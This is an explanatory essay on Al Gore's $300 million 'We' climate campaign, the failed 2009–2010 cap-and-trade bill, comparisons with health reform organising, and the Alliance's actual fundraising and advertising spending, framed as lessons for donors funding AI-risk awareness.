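# Al Gore's $300 million "We" campaign and its lessons for funding AI risk awareness

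## The campaign, the organisation behind it and the climate bill

The We campaign was an advertising and recruitment campaign about climate change that began in the United States in spring 2008. The Alliance for Climate Protection, a non-profit that former vice president Al Gore had founded two years earlier, announced it as a three-year, $300 million effort. The Alliance hoped to sign up 10 million people who would press politicians for laws to cut greenhouse gas emissions. It spent far less than it had announced. A climate bill passed the House of Representatives in June 2009, but in July 2010 the Senate's leaders gave up on passing their own version.

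A donor who wants laws on dangerous AI and thinks public pressure would bring them about would be making much the same bet as Gore. His campaign is worth studying because it had published targets and a real bill to support, so people can compare its promises with what happened.

### Gore and the Alliance

Gore was vice president under Bill Clinton from 1993 to 2001. He ran for president in 2000 and won the popular vote, but lost the election after a Supreme Court ruling. He then returned to environmental issues, on which he had written a book in 1992, and toured the country with a slide show on global warming. The slide show became the documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006), which won an Oscar. In 2007 Gore shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the international scientific body that assesses climate research. Lobe (2008) wrote in *Major Climate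 Campaign Hits U.S. Airwaves* that the prize gave Gore unprecedented stature, and that many Democrats were disappointed when he did not use it to run for president again.

Gore had two organisations. The Climate Project, in Nashville, taught volunteers to give the slide show in their own communities, and Gore had coached about 2,000 of them by the time of the launch. The Alliance did the campaigning. Most accounts date it to 2006, though *The Climate Reality Project*, a page on Gore's website, gives 2005. Its chief executive was Cathy Zoi, a former environmental aide in the Clinton administration who had recently run a similar campaign in Australia. Its board included prominent Republicans such as Lee Thomas, who had headed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under Ronald Reagan. In ABC News' *Al Gore launches campaign to fight global warming*, Thomas described climate change as also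 a matter of energy independence and national security. The Alliance needed people like him because it wanted to present its cause as belonging to neither party, and its founder had been the Democratic candidate in a bitterly disputed presidential election.

### The launch

Gore introduced the campaign on the television programme *60 Minutes* on March 30, 2008, and the first advertisement ran three days later. CBS News reported in *Gore Launches $300 Million Campaign* that the campaign would spend $300 million over three years and aimed to recruit more than 10 million activists, about one American in thirty, starting from a list of just over a million e-mail addresses. The announcement did not make entirely clear what counted as a recruit. Lobe described volunteers ready to give substantial time and resources, a much greater commitment than providing an e-mail address.

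About half the money had been pledged when the advertisements began. Gore put in his profits from the film and the book, his $750,000 share of the Nobel money and a matching gift. Zoi called the $300 million an initial sum and told the Associated Press that the Alliance might spend more later. South Africa's Mail & Guardian quoted Philip Clapp of the Pew Environment Group calling the resources "completely unprecedented in American politics". John Murry, a marketing professor at the University of Iowa, thought the campaign needed ten times as much. He pointed out that Coca-Cola and Pepsi each spent over a billion dollars a year to make people prefer one soft drink to another.

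Gore believed that the technology to cut emissions existed but that politicians lacked the will to require its use. He said they would listen once Americans demanded change "loud and clear". At the launch, he said that changing light bulbs mattered but changing the laws mattered much more. He was less concerned about the next president, since all three leading candidates in 2008 had promised to break with George W. Bush's refusal to limit emissions by law. John McCain, the Republican, had sponsored legislation to cut them by 60 percent from 1990 levels by 2050, and Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama favoured cuts of up to 80 percent. Gore wanted enough public demand for such promises to survive Congress.

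Zoi explained the plan to a group of bloggers, and Grist, an environmental news site, published the details. The Alliance's research had found that about 18 percent of Americans opposed climate action on ideological grounds, 9 or 10 percent were already active, and around 35 percent were taking small steps without understanding the problem well. Zoi called the rest "fearful and confused". The campaign would open with a general invitation to join. A second round of advertisements would pair political opponents to present the issue as nonpartisan. Online recruitment would receive 20 to 25 percent of the money. Partner organisations, including the Girl Scouts, the United Steelworkers and the National Audubon Society, would take the message to their members.

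The campaign was not yet backing a bill. Asked whether the Alliance would recommend particular legislation, Zoi said that it would inform people first and turn to policy later. The policies she named were a mandatory cap on carbon, more money for renewable energy and a halt to new coal plants that did not capture their emissions. In Australia the public had caught on faster than her team expected, so the team was able to turn to policy before an election. She did not know whether Americans would catch on as quickly.

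### Opinion and salience

Many people can consider an issue a big problem even when its salience, or how much it matters to them compared with other issues, is low. This was true of climate change in 2008. According to CBS News' *Al Gore's New Campaign*, 70 percent of Americans believed that global warming was a big problem, yet they ranked it near the very bottom of a list of 25 concerns. Someone who holds both views will tell a pollster that Congress should act but then vote on jobs, health care or the war in Iraq, so a politician can safely ignore that person's opinion on climate.

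Grist reported that the Alliance wanted 70 percent of the public to grasp the "urgency and solvability" of climate change and to make it one of their top three voting issues. Getting that many people to grasp the problem was demanding but perhaps within reach, since the same share already called warming a big problem. To become a top voting issue, climate change had to overtake some twenty other concerns in three years and stay in the top three while Congress debated.

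### How cap and trade works

The campaign came to support a cap-and-trade law, which limits total emissions and lets companies settle among themselves who makes the cuts. The government sets a total for each year and sells or gives away permits, usually called allowances, that add up to it. Companies can buy and sell these permits, but at the end of the period each company must hand back one for every ton it has emitted. A company that has too few permits pays a penalty and, in the acid rain programme that the United States already ran, also gives up an equal number of future permits, according to the EPA's *How Do Emissions Trading Programs Work?*.

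A classroom example from the Experimental Economics Center's *Cap-and-Trade Applied to Water Pollution* (2006) shows where the saving comes from. Two firms pollute the same river. Firm A discharges 110 units and can cut them for $10 each. Firm B, an older plant, discharges 100 units and has to pay $20 for each unit it cuts. The government caps the total at 150 and gives each firm 75 permits. Without trading, A must cut 35 units and B must cut 25. But B will gladly buy a permit for anything under $20, and A gains by selling one for anything over $10, because it can cut another unit of its own for that sum. Suppose that they agree on $15 and B buys 25 permits:

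| | No trading | B buys 25 permits at $15 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A cuts | 35 units for $350 | 60 units for $600 |
| Firm B cuts | 25 units for $500 | nothing |
| B pays A | nothing | $375 |
| A's net cost | $350 | $225 |
| B's net cost | $500 | $375 |
| Cost of all the cuts | $850 | $600 |
| Pollution remaining | 150 units | 150 units |

The river is equally clean in both columns, but the cuts cost $250 less in the second. The price of a permit affects only how the firms divide that saving. The example also shows why the politics of cap and trade depend so much on who receives the permits. Each permit is worth between $10 and $20, so a government that hands out 150 of them is giving the recipients $1,500 to $3,000.

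Congress had already authorised trading in sulphur dioxide permits in 1990 to deal with acid rain. Once fully in place, the programme capped emissions at 8.95 million tons a year, about half the 1980 level. NACAA's *Adopt Market-Based Emissions Reduction Programs*, a guide from the association of American air pollution agencies, judges the programme very successful but warns that other changes at power plants make it hard to tell how much of the decline it caused. It was a limited precedent for a carbon dioxide programme, because sulphur dioxide was a problem of power stations, whereas carbon dioxide comes from burning the fuels on which most of the economy runs.

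H.R. 2454, the American Clean Energy and Security Act, reached the House in 2009 and is often called Waxman-Markey after its two sponsors. Its cap would have cut covered emissions to 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83 percent below by 2050, according to the EPA's *Analysis of H.R. 2454*. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expected a permit for one ton to cost $28 in 2020. The government would sell 17 percent of that year's permits and give away the rest. About half of the permits' total value would go to businesses and some 30 percent fairly directly to households.

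The climate bill's apparent cost depended on which figure people quoted. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Estimated Costs to Households* (2009) estimates the gross cost of complying in 2020 at $110 billion, or about $890 per household. Most of that is the price of permits, and most of the permits' value would flow back to Americans as rebates, lower bills or returns on shares, leaving a net cost of $22 billion, or about $175 per household. Opponents could put the $890 figure in an advertisement, while supporters had to explain why the net cost was lower. On average, the poorest fifth of households would gain about $40 a year, the richest fifth would lose $245, and the fifth just below the richest would lose the most, about $340. None of these figures counts any benefit from slowing climate change.

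### Sixty votes

A bill needs a simple majority to pass the House. In the Senate, members can prolong debate on most bills indefinitely, a tactic known as the filibuster, and ending debate takes more than a simple majority. The Senate first adopted a rule for ending debate in 1917, with a two-thirds threshold, and lowered the threshold in 1975 to three-fifths, or 60 of the 100 senators (U.S. Senate, *About Filibusters and Cloture*). Certain budget measures are exempt from the 60-vote threshold, as nominations have been since the 2010s. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, calls 60 votes the de facto minimum for passing an ordinary law. The threshold still stands, and Greene (2026), in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*, found the party divided over whether to change it.

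The Senate's 60-vote rule is a problem for a campaign that works through public opinion. Forty-one senators can stop a bill, and every state elects two senators regardless of its population, so a law can have comfortable majority support nationally and still have no prospect of passing. The people whose demands count most are the constituents of the last few senators needed to reach 60. In 2009 and 2010, several of those senators came from states that mined coal or depended on it for electricity. Recruits in California counted towards the campaign's 10 million but put no pressure on those senators.

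### Charities, advocacy groups and trade associations

American tax law also affects what a campaign may say. Section 501(c) of the tax code sorts non-profit organisations into categories, three of which are relevant here.

A 501(c)(3) organisation is a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from their taxes. In exchange, the law tightly limits its lobbying. Under the clearer of the two tests, even the largest charity may spend no more than $1 million a year on lobbying, and no more than a quarter of that on urging the public to contact legislators about a bill. It may spend as much as it likes on education. An advertisement that describes the dangers of climate change and asks viewers to visit a website is generally education, but it becomes lobbying if it asks them to tell their senator to vote for a named bill.

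A 501(c)(4) organisation is an advocacy group that may lobby without limit for its cause, but donations to it are not tax-deductible. Trade associations and chambers of commerce, such as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, are 501(c)(6) organisations. They may also lobby freely and are funded largely by dues from member companies.

The Alliance began as a charity and later added a 501(c)(4) affiliate, the Climate Protection Action Fund, for lobbying and grassroots organising. A charity could legally run a campaign as large as the We campaign as long as it only raised concern about climate change. Once there was a bill to pass, the Alliance needed money that the affiliate could spend on lobbying.

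### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Gore trains 50 people at his barn in Tennessee to talk about climate change, and founds the Alliance and The Climate Project. |
| 2007 | *An Inconvenient Truth* wins an Oscar. Gore shares the Nobel Peace Prize. |
| March 30, 2008 | Gore announces the We campaign on *60 Minutes*. |
| April 2, 2008 | The first advertisement goes on air. |
| July 17, 2008 | Gore challenges the country to get all its electricity from carbon-free sources within ten years. The Alliance builds Repower America, the later phase of its campaign, around this goal. |
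| November 2008 | Voters elect Barack Obama and enlarge the Democratic majorities in Congress. |
| December 2008 | The Alliance and four environmental groups begin advertisements against "clean coal". |
| May 21, 2009 | The House Committee on Energy and Commerce reports H.R. 2454. |
| June 26, 2009 | The House passes H.R. 2454. |
| Autumn 2009 | Senators take up S. 1733, a similar bill. |
| March 2010 | The Alliance and The Climate Project merge and keep the Alliance's name. |
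| July 2010 | Senate leaders abandon the effort to pass cap and trade. |
| July 2011 | The Alliance becomes the Climate Reality Project. |

The renamed organisation went back to Gore's earlier work of training volunteers to speak and organise in their own communities. It also holds an annual broadcast called *24 Hours of Reality*. Gore is still its chairman. Its 2024 revenue was $23.8 million, according to InfluenceWatch's *Climate Reality Project*, a profile on a website critical of such groups. That is less than a quarter of the $100 million a year that the Alliance announced in 2008.

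## Choosing between advertising, insider bargaining and local organising

Gore left the White House convinced that a sympathetic administration could not get a climate law on its own. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit emissions, while he was vice president, but never ratified it. *Gore's job* (2008) quotes an interview with the journalist Mark Hertsgaard in which Gore blamed ExxonMobil and other companies for spending tens of millions of dollars to confuse people about the science. He said their advertising and lobbying had "conditioned the battlefield" in Washington, and so Congress blocked reform. Hertsgaard had the impression that Gore now meant to do the same in the other direction, by building so much public pressure that whoever won office would have to act.

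Gore had once been one of the timid politicians. *The Too Polite Revolution* (Bartosiewicz and Miley 2013), a history of the climate bill based on interviews with more than 75 people involved, points out that he made little mention of climate change when he ran for president in 2000. In The Nation's *Gore Warms Up*, he declined to revisit that decision, saying instead that the country was in deep denial and that politicians in both parties would have a hard time until the American people changed their minds.

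So Gore set out to change public opinion first. His statement on winning the Nobel Prize, reproduced in Hill Heat's *24 Hours of Reality*, describes the Alliance as devoted to changing public opinion about the urgency of the climate crisis. He thought this could happen quickly. Speaking at NYU School of Law in September 2006, he compared American politics to a mountainside where one tumbling rock can start a landslide, and cited California's new emissions law as a sign of movement. But such sudden shifts are hard to plan for, because until one starts, a campaign that is about to succeed looks much like one that is failing.

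### From an advertisement to a vote

Written out step by step, Gore's theory is a chain with five links:

1. **Exposure.** People have to see the message often enough to remember it, and they have to include people who do not already agree.
2. **Concern.** Viewers have to come to believe that the problem is serious and that something can be done about it, while opponents are telling them the opposite.
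3. **Salience.** The issue has to rise in people's priorities and stay there until Congress votes, which may be two years after the advertisement.
4. **Contact.** Some of these people have to call, write to or visit their legislators. They need to know that there is a bill and what to ask for, and they have to live where the legislator is undecided.
5. **Votes.** The legislator has to believe that the callers will remember the vote at the next election, and that they matter more than the people whom a yes vote would anger.

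*Al Gore* (Schweiger, 2010) quotes a 2010 newspaper article in which Gore said the public must demand that officials act, "or must replace them".

Money buys exposure directly, but it has less influence over each later step. A campaign does not need enormous numbers of people to contact their representatives. Ten million recruits, spread evenly, would have come to about 23,000 in each of the 435 House districts. If one in twenty had telephoned, every representative would have had more than a thousand calls. But the callers would have needed something specific to ask for, and the We campaign began without a bill.

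The law made the last link harder still, because a charity may not spend money to support or oppose candidates. The Alliance could remind politicians that voters might replace them, but it could not help voters do so. Its 501(c)(4) affiliate had more freedom, as long as electoral work was not its main activity. Bartosiewicz and Miley suspect that the ban on electoral spending hurt the environmental groups more than the limits on their lobbying did.

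### Bargaining with the companies

The U.S. Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) tried to influence Congress through large companies rather than through the public. Its founders assumed that members of Congress from coal states, and Republicans generally, would listen to large companies sooner than to environmentalists or the public. They also knew that industry could far outspend environmental groups. According to Bartosiewicz and Miley, electric utilities and the oil and gas industry spent nearly $492 million on lobbying in the two years before Obama took office, while environmental groups spent about $35 million. If some of those companies changed sides, environmentalists would not have to match industry's spending.

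USCAP grew out of conversations that began in 2004 between Jeffrey Immelt of General Electric, Jonathan Lash of the World Resources Institute and Fred Krupp of the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), who had helped to design the acid rain programme. It launched publicly in January 2007 and had 32 members by the end of 2008, including DuPont, Shell, BP, ConocoPhillips and five prominent environmental groups. Members paid up to $100,000 a year and had to involve their chief executives. Their staff met at a mediation firm's offices in Washington and discussed each point until everyone agreed, which one DuPont manager said took thousands of hours.

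The companies came because they expected regulation and wanted a say in it. As the same DuPont manager, Michael Parr, put it, "You're either at the table or on the menu". In April 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the EPA had the authority to regulate carbon dioxide as a pollutant. The companies preferred a single national market to EPA rules that might change with every president, or to fifty different state laws.

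On January 15, 2009, five days before Obama's inauguration, USCAP published a 24-page blueprint. It called for cutting emissions by as much as 80 percent from 2005 levels by 2050, with many free allowances at first and a generous supply of offsets, which let a company pay for cuts elsewhere instead of making its own. The House passed a bill along these lines less than six months later. USCAP had given the committee terms that some of the country's largest polluters had already accepted, which no advertising campaign could have done.

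The bargain favoured the companies, however, as the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol explains in *Naming the Problem* (2013), a study of the bill's failure. A company could negotiate inside USCAP for the most favourable terms and also belong to a trade association that was fighting the whole bill. Many companies did both. The American Petroleum Institute, the National Association of Manufacturers and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce all opposed climate legislation, and all had USCAP companies among their members. The environmental groups could not lobby for tougher terms than they had agreed to, because the coalition would then have fallen apart.

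Early in 2009, Henry Waxman, the House bill's chief sponsor, urged Krupp to push for deeper emissions cuts than USCAP was proposing. Krupp answered that the companies would be flexible about the cuts if they got free allowances, and Waxman was a little surprised to hear an environmentalist making industry's argument. Despite the concessions, Caterpillar withdrew its support for the House bill on the day of the vote, and ConocoPhillips also came out against it. Both companies left USCAP in February 2010, along with BP America.

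### Pressing members of Congress at home

Health care reformers saw the same opening in the 2008 election but prepared for it differently. That spring Atlantic Philanthropies, a foundation with little history in health policy, considered two proposals. FamiliesUSA, a consumer group, proposed to publicise the benefits of reform in 15 battleground states without committing its partners to a particular plan. Health Care for America Now (HCAN) proposed to unite unions, community groups and consumer groups in all 50 states behind a detailed set of principles. It would press nearly every Democrat in Congress, including those who already said they supported reform.

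Atlantic chose HCAN and gave it $27 million of the $47 million the coalition eventually raised. According to Skocpol, HCAN made sure its members were serious by requiring each organisation on the steering committee to assign two staff members and contribute at least $500,000 in resources, including $100,000 in cash, though smaller groups could pay less. HCAN also planned contracts with a lead organisation in each state so that it could hold that organisation to the events it had promised. By October 2008, a month before the election, more than 70 members of Congress, including Obama, had signed HCAN's principles.

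HCAN started at the fourth link in Gore's chain. It found organisations whose members already cared about health care and gave them something to ask for, rather than trying to make the whole country care more.

HCAN asked for a "public option", a government insurance plan that people could choose instead of a private one. Bartosiewicz and Miley say it wanted single-payer insurance, in which the government pays for everyone's care, but Skocpol, who draws on a book by HCAN's leader, Richard Kirsch, is more likely to be right. The difference matters to her argument because single-payer had no chance in Congress, whereas the public option was just about conceivable. HCAN could therefore excite the left and still work for the same bill as Democratic leaders. In January 2010 the Republican Scott Brown won a Senate seat in Massachusetts, and the Democrats lost their sixtieth vote. HCAN stopped insisting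 on the public option, after two years of demanding it, and kept pressing Democrats to pass what was left. Obama signed the law in March.

### How the climate campaign divided the work

Supporters of the climate bill separated the two jobs that HCAN had combined. In Skocpol's account, USCAP's insiders settled the details of the law, while pollsters, advertisers and field staff tried to create enough general goodwill for Congress to pass it. The public was meant to be "a kind of background chorus". Nobody expected ordinary people to care how the law would work, so they were given no part in shaping it.

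The arrangement left a gap at the fourth link. The We campaign's converts heard little about the bill, and those who knew it well had few constituents to send to a senator's office. In May 2009, with the House about to act, a Rasmussen poll found that only 24 percent of Americans knew that cap and trade had to do with the environment.

The Alliance hired organisers as well as buying advertising. In March 2009, under a new chief executive, Maggie Fox, it sent 80 newly hired organisers to North Carolina, Indiana, Michigan, Florida and other contested states, where they held dozens of town hall meetings. Fox told Bartosiewicz and Miley that the campaign and field staff later grew to 240 for the Senate effort. Skocpol notes the Alliance's claim to have organisers in more than two dozen states. She argues, however, that most of the money still went into television, and that paid staff who arrive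 from outside to stage events cannot do the work of local groups with their own members. The timing was also poor, since the first 80 started only weeks before the House committee voted.

In the summer of 2009, after the House vote, the environmental groups set up Clean Energy Works to build support for a Senate bill. Paul Tewes, who had run Obama's campaign in Iowa, led it, and more than 60 environmental, labour and religious groups took part. It sent veterans around the country by bus to talk about energy and national security, and held similar events with trade unions. Tewes said that his staff's mission was "to create an atmosphere" in which senators would feel more comfortable passing something, not to lobby for the bill. Skocpol describes the advertisers' role in a very similar way.

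Accounts disagree about Clean Energy Works' budget. Skocpol reports about 200 organisers in 28 states and about $50 million of mass advertising. But Tewes told Bartosiewicz and Miley that Clean Energy Works received as much as $50 million in all and spent about 60 percent of its funds on media, mostly television. That makes at most about $30 million of advertising, so Skocpol seems to have mistaken the whole budget for the advertising budget. Matthew Nisbet, a communication scholar who studied the bill's funding, cites a news report of only $3 million, which may well be correct for the few months it covers.

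On these figures Clean Energy Works had about as much money as HCAN. But HCAN was working across the country by mid-2008, and Clean Energy Works began a year later with about seven organisers for each state it covered. The most important weeks came in August 2009, when members of the Tea Party, the new conservative protest movement, filled the meetings that Democratic members of Congress held in their districts and shouted about "cap and tax". Clean Energy Works was still hiring and managed only a few events in reply. That same month EDF got into trouble for advertising on Craigslist for "progressive activists" at $90 a day.

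The large groups could have used an existing grassroots climate network, 1Sky. Founded in 2007, it had 643 partner organisations at its peak and some 2,300 field volunteers in 29 states. It raised about $5 million over three years. The Energy Foundation, one of the main funders of the campaign for cap and trade, gave it a single grant of $200,000, and other large funders turned it down. One of them told 1Sky's co-founder, Betsy Taylor, "I don't believe grassroots make any difference".

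### Would a climate version of HCAN have won?

Skocpol compares the climate and health reform campaigns because they had so much in common. They faced the same president, Congress and recession. Both proposed complicated regulated markets, and both faced opposition from rich industries and angry crowds. The climate bill even moved faster for most of 2009. Environmentalists most often told her that they lost because of the bad economy and Obama's lack of effort. She rejects both explanations because health reformers won in the same economy and made the same complaints about Obama.

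She argues that after Brown's victory, HCAN's affiliates kept pressing wavering Democrats, especially newly elected House members, when Congress would otherwise have abandoned the health bill. No comparable network outside Washington was pushing for any climate bill, and she concludes that the next attempt will need one.

But the two bills were in different positions when Brown won. The Senate had already passed health reform on Christmas Eve, with all 60 votes in the Democratic caucus, and Democrats could complete it through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. HCAN had to stop politicians from abandoning a reform that most of them had already voted for. The climate bill had never come to a vote on the Senate floor and still needed 60 senators. Some Democrats from coal and oil states were always going to oppose it, so it also needed Republicans. In the House,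 44 Democrats had voted no, and the bill passed only because eight Republicans voted yes. A network of unions and environmentalists can put much less pressure on a Republican than on a Democrat, particularly if the Republican is worried about a challenger from the right.

Skocpol acknowledges these differences. She calls the 60-vote rule, combined with the Democrats' regional divisions, insurmountable in 2009 and 2010, which seems to conflict with the idea that better organising would have saved the bill. The blogger Joe Romm insisted that Obama could have pushed the bill through by reconciliation. In a reply to her critics two months after her report, Skocpol (2013) answered that more than two dozen Democrats had voted in April 2009 to rule that out. She thinks that pressure from citizens in their home states could change such senators' minds next time. It might, but those senators may also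 have judged correctly that their voters did not want to pay more for electricity. Her argument is more convincing as advice for a later attempt than as an explanation of the bill's failure in 2010.

Health reform was also easier to organise around. Bartosiewicz and Miley call it a "family table" issue, because some 45 million Americans had no insurance and could see what the law might do for them. A carbon cap raises energy bills now to prevent damage later, much of it to other people. Skocpol concedes this made the climate advertisers' job harder. Her remedy is a "cap and dividend" bill, under which the government sells the permits instead of giving them away and returns most of the money to citizens as yearly cheques. Senators Maria Cantwell and Susan Collins introduced such a bill in December 2009, which ran to 39 pages and promised a family of four an average of $1,100 a year. Skocpol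 does not claim it could have passed, since it came late and had no broad coalition behind it. The Rockefeller Family Fund, which commissioned both her report and Bartosiewicz and Miley's, had supported cap and dividend. All three authors say the fund left them free to write what they liked.

It is uncertain how much HCAN achieved. Skocpol relies largely on Kirsch's book and on an evaluation written for Atlantic, HCAN's main funder. Senate insiders whom she and a colleague interviewed in January 2010 dismissed the coalition's efforts. Those interviews took place before the final two months, when she thinks HCAN mattered most, but she has to infer its influence from what local groups did and from the bill's passage. On climate, congressional staff told Bartosiewicz and Miley that they doubted any amount of public support would have changed the result, though they also said that politicians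 avoid hard votes until someone forces them.

A network can also turn against the bill that its funders want. 1Sky eventually opposed the final Senate version because it would have removed the EPA's authority to regulate greenhouse gases. HCAN, by contrast, accepted the loss of its main demand. A donor who had given 1Sky ten times as much in 2008 might have got a stronger bill, or paid for better organised opposition to the only bill available. HCAN's members had agreed their principles together at the start, which may be why the coalition survived giving one of them up. The large environmental groups instead presented 1Sky with a finished compromise and asked it, in Taylor's words, for "good soldiers".

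David Roberts, who covered the bill for Grist, agrees with Skocpol that small groups who care intensely beat large numbers who care a little. He cites the gun lobby's success against popular gun control measures as proof. But he thinks luck mattered more than she allows, and that with no filibuster, or a recession at a different time, the bill would have passed and people would now be praising USCAP's cleverness. Skocpol replies that those who remember 2010 as a near miss will run the same campaign again. Both warn that people tend to draw from the defeat whatever lesson they already believed. Bill McKibben, who organises protests and founded the activist group 350.org, had reason to welcome Skocpol's conclusion. He said she had performed "a real service", according to DeSmog's *Harvard Report Sets Path Towards US Climate Change Law* (2013).

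A later book by Karapin and Vogel, *When Federal Climate Policy Works*, casts doubt on all of these routes. According to a review, King's College London's *Unlearning climate change*, they found that federal climate policies came about only when they were narrow, put no new costs on industry and preferably did not mention climate change. If so, drawing public attention to a climate law might make it harder to pass. But the reviewer regards these policies as half-baked successes, and none was designed to limit the country's emissions, which the Alliance, USCAP and 1Sky all wanted.

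## Raising and spending the money

Gore's plan depended on a goal of $300 million over three years, but the Alliance never raised that much. By the end of 2009, when the climate bill had passed the House and was waiting in the Senate, the Alliance and its lobbying affiliate had spent about $115 million. Later accounts sometimes report the goal as the amount spent. *Alliance for Climate Protection*, a profile on SourceWatch, a website that follows public relations campaigns, describes the $300 million as "spent over three years".

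### Where the money came from

Grist's *Al Gore launches new climate campaign* reports that the Alliance's first money included Gore's profits from his film and book and $500,000 promised by the film's distributor, Paramount Classics. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Climate-Change Campaign Questioned* (2008) reported that Gore had contributed an estimated $2.7 million by the launch. That was less than 1 percent of the $300 million goal. Most of the other donors were anonymous, so outsiders could not tell who was paying for the campaign or how firm the promises were.

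Grist reported that before the launch, potential funders doubted that the big national environmental groups could make good use of tens of millions of dollars, because their earlier attempts to reach the public had achieved so little. The groups also worried that a formal alliance with Gore would make it harder to win over moderates and conservatives.

Each of the groups used climate change in its own fundraising appeals. Gore told their leaders in 2007 that the message "is chewed up" in this way and never helps build a mass movement (Nisbet 2011, *Clear Vision for the Next Decade of Public Debate*). He thought a single campaign would solve this problem.

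### Income and spending

Nisbet's report contains the most detailed accounts of the campaign. He got the Alliance's 2008 figures from its tax return and its 2009 figures directly from the Alliance. The Action Fund in the table is the Alliance's lobbying affiliate.

| Millions of dollars | 2008 | 2009 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance, raised | 88.3 | 16.0 | 104.3 |
| Action Fund, raised | – | 11.1 | 11.1 |
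| **Total raised** | **88.3** | **27.1** | **115.4** |
| Alliance, spent | 66.8 | 40.6 | 107.4 |
| Action Fund, spent | 0.15 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| **Total spent** | **67.0** | **47.8** | **114.8** |

After 21 of the campaign's 36 months, the two organisations had spent 38 percent of the $300 million goal, or about $114 million. At an even pace they would have spent $175 million.

The true total may be somewhat lower, because Nisbet adds the two organisations' spending together, which would double-count any money the Alliance gave to the Action Fund. In the extreme case, if all of the Action Fund's income came from the Alliance, the pair spent about $104 million, or 35 percent of the goal. The total could also be higher, because the 2009 figures cover programme activities and may leave out some administration and fundraising.

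Nisbet had no figures for 2010, and ProPublica's *The Alliance For Climate Protection*, an entry in a database of tax filings, gives amounts only from 2011. But to reach $300 million, the Alliance would have had to spend another $185 million in the campaign's remaining fifteen months, nearly three times what it spent in 2008. The later accounts show no sign of spending on that scale. In 2011 the Alliance took in $19.2 million and spent $13.8 million. It finished that year with net assets of $12.1 million, which implies that it started with only about $6.7 million. Even if it spent as much in 2010 as in 2008, the three-year total would have been around $180 million.

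The launch announcement is also hard to reconcile with these accounts, because half of the $300 million, or $150 million, is more than the two organisations received in 2008 and 2009 together. Some of the money may have arrived before 2008, some pledges may have carried conditions, and some donors may not have paid.

The Alliance's own income fell by more than 80 percent between 2008 and 2009. Part of the drop may be bookkeeping, since American charities generally record an unconditional pledge as income in the year it is made, even if the cash comes later. The financial crisis of autumn 2008 must have reduced donations too, and some donors may have thought after Obama's election that the hard part was over. The Alliance and the Action Fund spent $67 million in 2008, when no climate law could have got past the Bush White House, and $48 million in 2009, when the House voted on a climate bill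 and the Senate took up its own.

Skocpol gives a much higher figure for the Alliance's funding, "about $80-$100 million annually", and describes the group as active from 2006. She cites the Alliance's mission statement, a book by the journalist Eric Pooley and an article from Grist (2009), but no financial accounts. In the article, Gore calls his groups "multi-hundred-million-dollar" organisations. Similar numbers had been in the press since before the launch, when Elias wrote in *Global Warming* that the campaign would cost more than $100 million a year. The Alliance's 2008 income falls within Skocpol's range, but its 2009 income is far outside it. Her comparison with health reform still holds after this correction, since $115 million is more than twice the $47 million that HCAN raised.

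### What the money bought

The Alliance told Nisbet that it spent $34 million on advertising in 2009. That was 71 percent of the two organisations' total spending that year. The other $14 million or so covered organisers in the states, online recruitment and the rest of the staff, which supports Skocpol's complaint that television got most of the money.

Spread over some 230 million American adults, $34 million comes to about 15 cents each for the year. This average doesn't show where the Alliance advertised. If it had bought time only in states that together held a tenth of the population, it could have spent $1.50 on each adult there. The average also excludes whatever the Alliance spent on advertising in 2008 and the free attention Gore attracted when he appeared on television.

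Many of the advertisements sent viewers to a website where they could sign up. By the end of 2009 the Alliance had 2.5 million "members", people who had agreed to receive news and alerts. This was a quarter of its goal. The launch had promised 10 million volunteers. Mail & Guardian's *Gore to recruit 10-million-strong green army* (2008) pointed out that this would be twice as many people as had marched against the Vietnam War or for civil rights in the 1960s.

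Dividing the $115 million by 2.5 million sign-ups gives $46 each, compared with the $30 that the original goals implied. The $46 overstates the price of an e-mail address, because the same money paid for organisers and for advertisements meant to affect people who never visited the website. But the Alliance had started with a list of just over a million addresses. If the 2.5 million includes them, the campaign added only about 1.5 million people, at up to $77 each. The published totals don't show how many of these people called a senator or how many lived in a state where a call could matter, and a donor would need to know both.

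### The cost of announcing a large budget

The campaign got more attention by announcing $300 million than it could have by announcing only the money it already had. HuffPost repeated the Washington Post's description of it as one of the most ambitious and costly advocacy campaigns in American history. Mongabay's *Gore to spend $300 million on global warming ads* (2008) compared it to the spending of the Ad Council, which produces the country's best-known public service advertisements, and to a national anti-smoking campaign. A large figure can also encourage donors, who may prefer to support a campaign that looks likely to succeed.

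The announced budget also encouraged the other side's donors. The American Coalition for Clean Coal Electricity, a group funded by coal companies and their allies, told its members about the $100 million a year that Gore was supposed to be spending and asked them for more money. Nisbet takes this from Pooley's book, which draws on several hundred interviews from 2007 to 2009. The coalition spent $31 million on advertising in 2009. The Alliance spent slightly more, about a third of the supposed $100 million.

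It is uncertain how much extra the coalition raised this way. Its predecessor, Americans for Balanced Energy Choices, was already spending about $35 million on the 2008 election when Gore launched his campaign, according to PR Watch's *Glover Park Group Fights for (and Against) Climate Protection*. Mulkern (2009), in *IRS Disclosures Show Extent of Oil and Coal Groups' Outreach*, reported that the coalition spent nearly $40 million in 2008 on advertising, local organising and communicating with governments. It spent a total of $47 million in 2009, perhaps a fifth more, although the two totals may not cover the same activities. By 2009 coal companies had a better reason to give than Gore's budget, because the House was about to pass a limit on carbon dioxide. Gore's announcement probably gave the coalition a useful argument for a fundraising appeal it would have made anyway.

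The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, spent even more, putting $75 million into public relations and advertising in 2008, by Mulkern's account. Together the oil and coal groups spent about $115 million that year, the same amount the Alliance and its affiliate spent in two years.

### Advertising for and against the bill

For 2009, Nisbet compiled the advertising spending of the main organisations on each side from their tax returns and from the Alliance's own figures:

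| Supporters of a cap | Millions | Opponents | Millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance for Climate Protection | $34.0 | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | $71.0 |
| Environmental Defense Fund | $9.6 | American Petroleum Institute | $57.0 |
| Natural Resources Defense Council | $2.3 | American Coalition for Clean Coal Electricity | $31.0 |
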